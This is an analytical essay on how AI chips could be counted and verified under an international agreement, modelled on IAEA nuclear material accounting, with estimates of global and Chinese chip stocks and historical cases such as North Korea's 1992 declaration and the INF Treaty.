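Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so accounting for them is more like counting fuel assemblies at a reactor than measuring dissolved plutonium. The IAEA calls a site an item facility if all the nuclear material there stays in separate, intact items, as it does at most reactors and fuel stores. Inspectors at these sites count the items, check their identities and confirm that nobody has altered them. MUF at an item facility should be zero, according to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*. The IAEA runs its statistical test of MUF only on bulk material.

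A chip account therefore has no equivalent of sigma-MUF, but it does have serial numbers. If ten chips are missing, inspectors can tell which ten and ask who last had them, which they cannot do for 10 kg of plutonium missing from a tank.

Chip fabrication does resemble a bulk plant. Factories print many chips at once on a silicon wafer, and some chips on each wafer don't work, so the number of good chips in the factory is an estimate until they are tested. Some nuclear plants handle material both in bulk and as items, and the IAEA can divide them into several material balance areas so that each stage has a separate account. A chip account could put the boundary at final testing and count only working, numbered chips from then on.

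### The chip balance

The account for a country over one year is:

chip gap = (opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped) − chips counted

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, adds 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 20,000. Its books should show 1,230,000. If inspectors count 1,228,500, the chip gap is 1,500.

The opening stock is normally the previous year's count, though in the first year inspectors have only the country's own declaration.

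New chips are easier to check, because two parties record them. A factory's output should match its deliveries, and one country's exports should match another's imports. The main complication is timing. If 5,000 chips are at sea on the day of the stock-take, the exporter may have removed them from its books before the importer has added them, leaving them out of both accounts for a few weeks. Requiring the exporter to keep the chips on its books until the importer confirms their arrival would avoid this gap.

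A country that wanted to hide 5,000 chips could record them as destroyed, and there would be no importer whose records could contradict the entry. The false entry would be the chip version of a "MUF tuner", like overstated waste at a plutonium plant. MIRI's draft treaty guards against this by requiring certified destruction.

An operator could distort the count by moving servers while it is under way and showing inspectors the same ones at two sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the declared chips stay there. Comparing serial numbers between sites would also reveal the double counting, provided the numbers were genuine.

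Comparing serial numbers can reveal discrepancies that comparing totals misses. Suppose the books list 100,000 chips and inspectors count exactly 100,000, but 500 listed chips are missing and 500 of the chips present are unlisted. The chip gap is zero even though the account contains 1,000 discrepancies. Someone could have replaced 500 chips without recording it, or sold 500 new chips and filled the racks with old ones. Inspectors need to report missing and unlisted chips separately, because subtracting one from the other hides both.

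The same applies to totals for a whole country. If one data centre is 200 chips short and another has 200 too many, someone probably failed to record a transfer between them, and checking the serial numbers can confirm this.

Small holdings need a different arrangement, since nobody would open a separate account for a university laboratory with 20 chips. Nuclear accountants cover small users with a "catch-all" material balance area, a single account for many locations across a country. A chip register could group small owners in the same way, but a gap in the catch-all account would give little information about where the loss occurred.

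### Chips, boards and servers

The equation works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B200 joins two pieces of silicon in a single package, so a register has to specify whether that is one chip or two. Otherwise, two people counting carefully in the same building could report totals that differ by a factor of two.

Chips are also rarely shipped on their own. In a common design, each H100 sits on its own module, eight modules plug into one board, and the board goes into a server. The module, the board and the server can each have a serial number. A sales invoice may list only servers, while the software that runs a data centre identifies individual modules. An account that mixes these records will contain gaps even if no chips are missing.

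Repairs make chips even harder to track. When a technician replaces a faulty module, the server keeps its serial number but now contains a different chip. A register that lists only servers will not show that the old chip was removed. The register therefore needs to record which chips are in each server, and staff need to update it after every repair.

Nuclear operators already submit a physical inventory listing, which itemises the type, quantity, form and location of all the material at a site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a possible equivalent for each data centre, called a "Hardware Inventory Report". It would list the AI chips along with the ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

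The extra detail could help inspectors check the chip count. If a hall had boards, network connections and cooling for 14,000 eight-chip servers but only 12,500 servers on its list, inspectors would have reason to ask about the other 1,500. Rivals could also learn a great deal from the reports about how a company builds its systems, so Krawec suggests that companies submit them in confidence. Krawec considers the idea sound in principle but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

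### Failures, repairs and scrap

Honest owners regularly take chips out of service, for example because of faults. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 58.7% of them, or about 246, to problems with the chips (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If every fault affected a different chip, that is 1.5% of the chips in 54 days, or roughly 10% a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would have about 100,000 faults a year.

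Far fewer than 100,000 chips would leave the account, because restarting a chip clears many faults and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. The figure also comes from a single cluster that Meta was using heavily, and newer chips may fail more or less often. If one fault in five led to a chip's removal, the country would lose 20,000 chips a year to failure.

Retirement could matter more than failure. If owners replace chips after five years on average, a steady stock of a million chips loses 200,000 a year this way. Adding the 20,000 failures brings the yearly loss to 220,000. If staff forget to record 1% of these, the books will show 2,200 chips that no longer exist. These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a large country could have a gap of thousands of chips without anyone hiding or stealing one.

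A forgotten removal always leaves the books too high, unlike errors in weighing plutonium, which can fall on either side of zero. If staff forget removals more often than arrivals, honest countries will tend to show missing chips, and the gap will grow every year until someone corrects the records. But each of the 2,200 chips has a serial number and a last known owner, so inspectors can pick 50 and ask for the repair tickets or the recycler's receipts. If the owner can produce good evidence for nearly all of the 50, an innocent explanation for the rest becomes much more plausible.

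Chips recorded as broken can also return to use. An owner may send a faulty module back to the manufacturer and receive a replacement with a different serial number. The manufacturer may then repair the old module and send it to a customer in another country, while the register still lists it as broken. Someone may also take six working modules from a wrecked eight-chip server and install them elsewhere, so a certificate that the server was destroyed should not be enough to remove all eight chips from the register.

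Nuclear accounts allow for similar reversals, with separate entries for material retrieved from stored waste and for accidental gains. A chip register would need entries for "in repair" and "returned to service", and would need to keep each chip's original serial number throughout.

Unused stock is also a problem, because software that can identify a chip in a running server can't reach one in a box. A company may keep thousands of chips in boxes while it waits for a building or a power connection. To check them, inspectors have to rely on the labels or open the boxes and test the contents. They could then seal the boxes and check only the seals on later visits.

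### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a sample instead of every chip by drawing serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. They need to start from the register to detect missing chips, because a missing chip could never be picked from the racks. Picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the register might, however, reveal chips that the owner had not declared.

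Let N be the number of chips on the register, d the number missing and n the number that inspectors check. Any given missing chip escapes selection with a probability of about 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors are willing to accept a probability β of missing the loss entirely, they set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

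The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many nuclear items to verify. For a register of 100,000 chips and a β of 0.05, which means a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, it gives the following results:

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Share of the stock checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 26% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

Detecting a small loss takes many more checks than detecting a large one. An inspection of 300 chips that would almost certainly reveal a shortage of 1,000 has only a 26% chance of revealing a shortage of 100, and a 3% chance of revealing one of ten. For large stocks, the number of checks needed depends mainly on the proportion missing. About 300 checks would also be enough for a country with a million chips if 10,000 were missing, but finding a shortage of 1,000 among that million would take about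 3,000 checks.

Inspectors of chips can nevertheless detect a smaller loss by doing more work, up to a full count that would reveal a single missing chip. Inspectors of bulk plutonium lack this option because measurement error limits what a yearly balance at a large plant can detect, however many inspectors there are.

The formula also has to reflect computing power, because more powerful chips require larger samples. The IAEA calculates d by dividing the amount of missing material it wants to be able to detect by the average amount in each item. Suppose inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip on the register is worth one H100-equivalent, d is 1,000 and they need 300 checks. If each chip is worth two, a cheat needs to remove only 500 chips, and inspectors need about 600 checks.

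The number of visits inspectors need also depends on how the chips are removed. A register of 100,000 chips might cover 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If someone removes 125 whole servers, 1,000 chips are gone, and inspectors must check about 300 randomly chosen servers to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. If someone instead takes one chip from each of 1,000 servers, about 38 visits give the same chance, provided inspectors examine every chip in each server. Inspectors who only check that the server is there would miss this second kind of loss. To detect either kind, inspectors should plan for 300 visits and examine the contents each time.

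These figures hold only if a check settles whether the object is a genuine, working chip of the declared type. The IAEA makes a similar assumption when it treats measurement error as negligible. If inspectors recognise a fake only half the time, they need twice as many checks for the same chance of finding at least one, or about 600 when 1,000 of 100,000 chips are fake. If they can't recognise fakes at all, they could check all 100,000 chips without finding any.

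### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that a group of smugglers tried to exploit this weakness. A March 2026 press release from the Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Chang worked at its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor.

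According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, while the defendants conspired to send servers on to China without a licence. Prosecutors say the group put thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to be storing the real machines. They allege that the group used replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the preparations for that inspection to December 2025.

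Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun's plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw or the other defendants. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. In December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, in the indictment that also refers to Megaspeed. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that the Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives.

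If the allegations are true, the scheme was the chip version of "diversion into D", in which an operator removes material and leaves the records unchanged. The books listed servers, and an inspector who counted the objects that looked like servers would have found a chip gap of zero. The IAEA calls an item a "gross defect" if all or most of its contents are missing, and a "partial defect" if only some are. An eight-chip server with only five chips in it would be a partial defect. The agency divides its sample among several testing methods, because a quick test that reveals an empty container may not reveal a half-empty one.

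Chip inspectors could do the same, checking many servers briefly and testing a few thoroughly. The thorough tests would be very effective at detecting replicas on the scale that prosecutors describe. If every server in a warehouse is fake, testing any one is enough. If half are fake, testing five chosen at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. But the inspectors must choose the servers themselves, and they need the power and equipment to run them, which a storage warehouse may not have.

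The case suggests that people will go to considerable trouble to defeat a visual check when the goods are worth billions of dollars. It is not evidence that inspections usually fail, because the Justice Department does not say in its release whether the replicas deceived either set of inspectors. Scher and Thiergart assume that inspectors under an AI agreement would mainly be up against well-resourced governments, which could presumably make better replicas than a smuggling ring.

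### Place, owner and user

Even a genuine chip in the right place may be used by someone the register does not mention. A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to a company in Singapore and run calculations for a customer in China. The chip's location determines which government can let inspectors in. The owner can sell or move it, and the user decides what it computes.

| Entry | What changes it | How inspectors could check it |
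|---|---|---|
| Place | Shipping the chip | Visiting the site |
| Owner | Selling the chip or the company that holds it | Contracts and company records |
| User | Renting out computing time | Rental contracts and computing logs |

If countries count chips on different bases, the world total will be wrong even if every country's figure is accurate. Suppose an American company owns 10,000 chips in Malaysia. If Malaysia reports the chips on its territory and the United States reports the chips its companies own, the world total includes these chips twice. If Malaysia reports the chips its companies own and the United States reports the chips on its territory, the total leaves them out. Location is the best basis for the main account because a chip can be in only one place at a time and inspectors can see it there.

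But a chip's location doesn't always show who benefits from it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents from Chinese entities. It found at least eleven entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. The documents show demand for rented chips, but not how much computing the entities obtained. A customer could also switch from one rented cluster to another within a day, much faster than anyone could ship the hardware.

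An account of users therefore has to cover time as well as chips, usually in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done, lets inspectors verify the record, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

The stock of chips and their use are separate accounts, and a small gap in the account of use can be as serious as a large gap in the account of stock. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify how 99% of that time was used, 2.16 million chip-hours remain unverified, which is as much as 1,000 chips could provide by running continuously for the whole period. This gap could exist even if all 100,000 chips stayed in their racks.

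Verifying how chips are used is also much less exact than counting them. Inspectors might repeat a sample of the declared calculations on a computer that both sides trust, or try to infer the type of work from measurements such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expect the repeat calculations to be hard to arrange, and think power readings alone would probably be inadequate against a government trying to deceive inspectors. A record of chip-hours would therefore contain real uncertainty about what even honest users had done, which would make it more like the account of a bulk plutonium plant than a list of numbered objects.

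### The count-and-cap objection

Dodge and Hochberg argue that the whole approach rests on a category error. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Arms control, in their account, works by counting weapons and capping their number. AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the inputs to it, such as computing power, factories, talent and energy. The same AI model can write a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They add that neither inspections nor ceilings suit the things that matter, which they list as chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument,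 and that they edited it.)

The objection is stronger against treaties that count missiles than against the nuclear system that chip accounting is based on. In countries without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors account for material in peaceful use, not for bombs, and the NPT protects those countries' right to use nuclear energy. Uranium, like AI chips, is an input with both civilian and military uses. The account doesn't have to limit how much uranium a country has, because its purpose is to show whether any has left peaceful use. A chip account could likewise let a country own as many chips as it wanted while an agreement restricted certain kinds of training.

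Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would also require some form of chip accounting. They want the United States and its allies to deny China and other adversaries access to advanced hardware, cloud services and "the chips already in the wild". A government can't enforce a rule about chips already sold without some idea of where they are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that export controls don't depend on an adversary's cooperation, whereas an agreement does. That is a serious argument about who should keep the account and whether to trust China's entries, but in making it they would still be accepting that chips are worth tracking.

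Part of their objection still holds. Plutonium in civilian fuel has to be removed and processed before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. A chip can switch from permitted work to a banned training run without leaving its rack, so even a perfect count of chips would not detect the change. Inspectors can use the count to work out the most computing a declared site could do, but they need the separate account of chip-hours to find out what it did. Anyone who thinks reliable checks on use are impossible has good reason to doubt that counting chips would be enough.

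Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that governments would act on what inspectors found. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles, they point out, knew that Germany was violating its limits on arms but lacked the political will to enforce them, so better records would not have helped.

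## The opening declaration and the chips it misses

The first opening stock in a chip account is the government's own declaration, so any error in it carries into every later balance. Suppose a country owns 105,000 chips and declares 100,000. Over the next year it adds 30,000 chips, scraps 10,000, and records both figures correctly. Its books show 120,000 chips, inspectors count 120,000, and the chip gap is zero, although the country now owns 125,000. The 5,000 undeclared chips will be missing from both the books and the count in every later year.

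Inspectors would discover an overstated declaration at the first full count. If the country owned 100,000 chips but declared 105,000, they would find 5,000 too few and could ask for the missing ones by serial number. Stock accounts are therefore more likely to reveal an overstated declaration than an understated one.

Undeclared chips also matter more as the declared stock shrinks. If the country with 105,000 chips agreed to destroy 90% of the 100,000 it had declared, it would keep 10,000 declared chips and 5,000 hidden ones. That is a total of 15,000, or 50% more than the other parties believed it had.

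### Finding chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can sample serial numbers from a country's own register to check whether its declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. To check completeness, they need a list that the declaring government did not write, ideally the manufacturers' sales records. They could draw 300 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's records and look for each one in the participating countries' registers. If 1% of the chips in Nvidia's records were missing from the registers, a sample of that size would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting the omission, as with checks on declared chips.

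If a chip's serial number appeared in no register, inspectors could not tell from that alone which country had the chip, but the first buyer's name would give them a place to start. Chips in countries outside the agreement would also be missing from the registers. The test would be less convincing for chips made by Huawei, the leading Chinese manufacturer, because the records would come from a company under the authority of the government being inspected. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to Nvidia's records of its American sales.

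Nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on what governments had declared. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger version, although an undiscovered program would not appear in that record.

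### What is publicly known about the world's stock

Epoch AI's estimates are the best public substitute for a register. Koopmanschap and Barten take from them a total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. These figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also assign only 1.12 million to China, which is far too few to be physical chips. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025 alone, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The number does fit as a measure of computing power, since Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts Chinese companies at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents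 at the end of 2025.

The distinction matters because inspectors count objects, and chips differ widely in computing power. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, but together they amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. A single B200 amounts to about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

Governments would also have to agree on a formula for comparing chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares them by the number of 8-bit operations they can perform each second, and uses the 16-bit speed of chips that have no 8-bit mode. The formula in MIRI's draft treaty multiplies speed by bit length. The two methods give the same result for a chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A chip that is no faster at 8 bits counts for twice as much under the treaty's formula. AMD's MI250X, for example, counts as about 0.19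 H100-equivalents in Epoch's data and would count as about 0.39 under the treaty.

Most of the known computing power belongs to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data attributes about 850,000 more to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and about 550,000 to the AI developer xAI. Together, these seven companies account for about 15.7 million. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and about 3.4 million to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and projects that national governments promote.

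Epoch estimated how many chips each "known owner" has, without tracking individual chips from the factory to a buyer. Its figure for Microsoft, for instance, relies on analysts' estimates that the company accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If a large customer had quietly resold 50,000 chips, the estimate would be the same. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit may be too low, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, and the data centers Epoch has mapped hold only about 3 million H100-equivalents.

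An opening declaration would also have to cover chips that nobody was using yet. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million would have been with server assemblers, in transit or in storage. The 20 million also excludes chips that manufacturers had not yet sold. Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at that time.

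These figures are a year old, and the stock has been growing quickly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

### How analysts estimate the number of chips

Few chipmakers publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts usually work backwards from money. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data begins with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, removes a small share for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides by an estimated price:

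number of chips = revenue from that model ÷ average price

Estimating the number of chips from revenue requires an average price, which is the least certain input. Epoch estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, through October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000. Both prices are plausible, because large customers pay less than small ones and some of the revenue comes from complete servers.

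Even for Nvidia, the company with the best public data, Epoch's model differs from the company's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two totals differ by only about 2%, because the errors partly cancel. But a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the model's total for computing power is about 7% too low by Huang's figures. The shortfall is 850,000 H100-equivalents, as much as CoreWeave owns.

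Other companies require different methods. Epoch estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips partly from the size of the data centers that house them, which suggested 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's own figure was 1.4 million. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, gives unit numbers in its annual report. It made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its inventory grew by about 10,000. Epoch estimates that around 7,000 of the chips sold were small ones for devices outside data centers, which an account of AI chips should leave out.

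Sales since 2022 also differ somewhat from the present stock, because they include chips that have since burned out and omit older chips that still work. The omission is small for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's AI computing power.

### Three totals for China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about China and technology, tries to add up every source of computing power available to Chinese companies. It arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

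| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Huawei made about 701,000 of the Chinese-made H100-equivalents. Adding only Huawei's chips to the legal purchases gives 1.16 million, which matches the figure in Chip Briefing. Including smaller Chinese makers and smuggled chips raises the total to 1.8 million, and including rented chips raises it to 2.8 million. The totals therefore differ mostly because they count different sets of chips. If countries declared the chips on their own territory, the figure to compare with China's declaration would be 1.8 million, and the countries where Chinese companies rent chips would declare the rest.

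ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their AI models. It too came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rest on many uncertain assumptions, and ChinaTalk considers its number very unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

The choice of chip models can change a total as much as the choice of territory. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, more than all the H20s Nvidia is thought to have sold there from early 2024 until the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. IDC must have included other models or counted shipments at a different point in the supply chain.

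Official figures can be ambiguous too. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, but 800,000 if they counted 8-bit operations. If a government submitted such a number as its opening declaration, inspectors would not know whether it was close to ChinaTalk's estimate or half of it.

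### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's production differ even more than estimates of Nvidia's sales. Its main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C. Analysts, journalists and officials published these figures for the year:

| Estimate | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, production capacity | not given | not given | 200,000 or fewer |
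| Financial Times, Huawei's plan | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| IDC, shipments after the year ended | not given | not given | about 812,000 |

SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C is more than twice Bloomberg's. Part of the difference may come from the unit, since each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about 1.46 million dies (152,000 + 2 × 653,000). Bloomberg's sources expected at most 1 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. SemiAnalysis's die count is about 46% above that maximum.

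Another source of disagreement is yield, the share of chips that work when they leave the production line. Tsai and Li, citing the Financial Times, report that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Reaching that target would increase output by about half without any extra wafers. An outsider who knew exactly how many wafers the factory used could still misjudge its output by that much.

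Analysts also disagree about which chips count as Chinese production. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. An estimate of output from Chinese factories alone would miss every chip that Huawei built from this stockpile. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei's capacity for 2025 was "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Epoch suggests that this low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

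Even estimates with similar totals can imply different amounts of computing power. SemiAnalysis's total is 15% higher than Bernstein's, but it includes many more of the powerful 910Cs. Epoch's conversion rates work out to about 0.35 H100-equivalents for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 40% more computing power than Bernstein's.

Epoch settled on 800,000 chips, mostly because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail than the others. IDC's later count supports that choice, though it covers shipments rather than production. An underestimate would be especially risky for inspectors. If they had believed Huawei could make only 200,000 chips, a Chinese declaration of 200,000 would have looked complete even if it left out 600,000.

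A declaration that covered only finished chips would leave out the dies still in storage, and chips built from them later could go unrecorded unless inspectors monitored the packaging plants. Packaged in pairs, 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as Epoch attributes to all Chinese companies. Huawei has already used some of the dies, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how quickly it can turn the rest into chips.

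### Why a government might declare too few

Governments would have to compile their declarations mainly from company reports, and companies with smuggled chips have a strong reason to leave those chips out. If a Chinese company registered the serial number of a smuggled H100, Nvidia could look up the first buyer, and American investigators could trace the sale from there. The company would expose its supplier to prosecution and probably lose its source of new chips. It could avoid this risk by declaring only the chips it had bought openly. The government might then sign an incomplete declaration in good faith.

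Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If Chinese companies declared all their other chips and none of these, the declaration would leave out roughly a fifth to a half of the country's computing power. An amnesty for late declarations might add some of the missing chips to the register, but only if both suppliers and owners believed they would not be punished.

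A government could also omit chips on purpose, to protect a military site or a secret AI project. From outside, this would look the same as an honest declaration based on companies' false reports. Inspectors who found 20,000 undeclared chips at a private data center would have to find out who had known about them.

Some governments might prefer to declare too many chips. If an agreement let each country keep a fixed share of its opening stock, a larger declaration would mean a larger allowance. Inspectors would discover invented chips at the first count, but a government could search its warehouses for obsolete chips and register those, and inspectors would have to accept them because they exist. Setting the allowance in H100-equivalents would make this less worthwhile, since obsolete chips would count for less.

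Governments may also not know what chips companies on their territory own or what the companies use them for. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served customers based in China, and none would say. It argues that the US government needs new reporting rules to find out. An agreement would require countries to collect, within months, information that many companies would consider commercially sensitive.

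### North Korea's first report

North Korea is the best-known case of inspectors catching an incomplete opening declaration. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and it submitted its initial report on 4 May, according to the IAEA. Officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it was all they had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

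Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. Plutonium and waste from a single operation come from the same fuel, so the samples should have matched, but they did not. The mix of isotopes in the waste indicated that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA concluded that there had been several operations rather than one. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong, but they had not found any of the undeclared plutonium. They could not tell from the samples whether it amounted to grams or kilograms, so they could not say whether there was enough for a bomb.

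The IAEA said that mistakes in such reports were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. North Korea resolved some minor discrepancies, but the major ones remained after talks that ran from the summer of 1992 to February 1993, when the IAEA's governing board called for access to additional information and sites. A year and a half later, the IAEA (1994) reported that it had not obtained that access and that the discrepancies had not changed. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) repeated that the agency could not verify whether the 1992 declaration was correct or complete.

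Inspectors could track the materials used to make chips, even though chips leave no chemical waste. An H100 contains five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). If a packaging plant received 5 million stacks and declared 800,000 H100s, which need only 4 million, inspectors could ask what had happened to the other 1 million. As in North Korea, they would know that something was missing before they knew where it was. They would also know roughly how much was missing, because memory stacks, like chips, can be counted individually.

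### South Africa and the United States

South Africa's account ended differently. The country joined the NPT in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors then had to determine whether the declared stock included all the uranium from the weapons program. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced over its lifetime, and South Africa let them visit sites they had not previously seen. They concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's past production, although a small hidden quantity remained possible because the estimate had a margin of error.

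A country that tries to reconstruct decades of production can be left with a large unexplained difference, even with full access to its own sites. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium since 1944. The government had made or acquired about 111 tonnes, of which 2.8 tonnes was listed as "inventory difference", the American term for MUF. That is 2.5% of the total, or 350 significant quantities. The department controlled the sites and held the surviving records, but it could not go back and measure plutonium that had passed through its plants in the 1940s and 1950s, when instruments were poor and staff had only rough estimates of what went into the waste. The gap is not evidence of a secret American program, since the United States was openly building nuclear weapons.

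Chip accounts have an advantage here because most of the world's AI computing power is only a few years old, so many of the invoices, shipping papers and factory test results should still exist. More of these records will be lost as companies close, change their software and scrap old servers. A government could start preserving them before any agreement was in sight.

### The Soviet SS-20 missiles

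Missiles are a better comparison for chips than plutonium is, because inspectors can count them one by one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side first declared how many it had and where they were. The most important Soviet missile covered by the treaty was the SS-20, which could hit targets across Western Europe from a mobile launcher.

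American satellites could find the bases where the SS-20s were deployed, but spare missiles in storage were much harder to count. US analysts therefore had to estimate how many the Soviet Union had produced, and they disagreed. Critics of the treaty argued that the Soviet Union had built several hundred more than it had declared. The CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) was a background paper for a Senate intelligence committee hearing on the treaty that February. The analysts had to infer a total from incomplete knowledge of factories, much as those who estimate Huawei's output do now.

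American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy the last of 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991 (Harahan, 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). This confirmed that the declared missiles had existed and were gone, but it could not prove that there had never been any others. Baker, however, knows of no major failure in the INF Treaty's verification.

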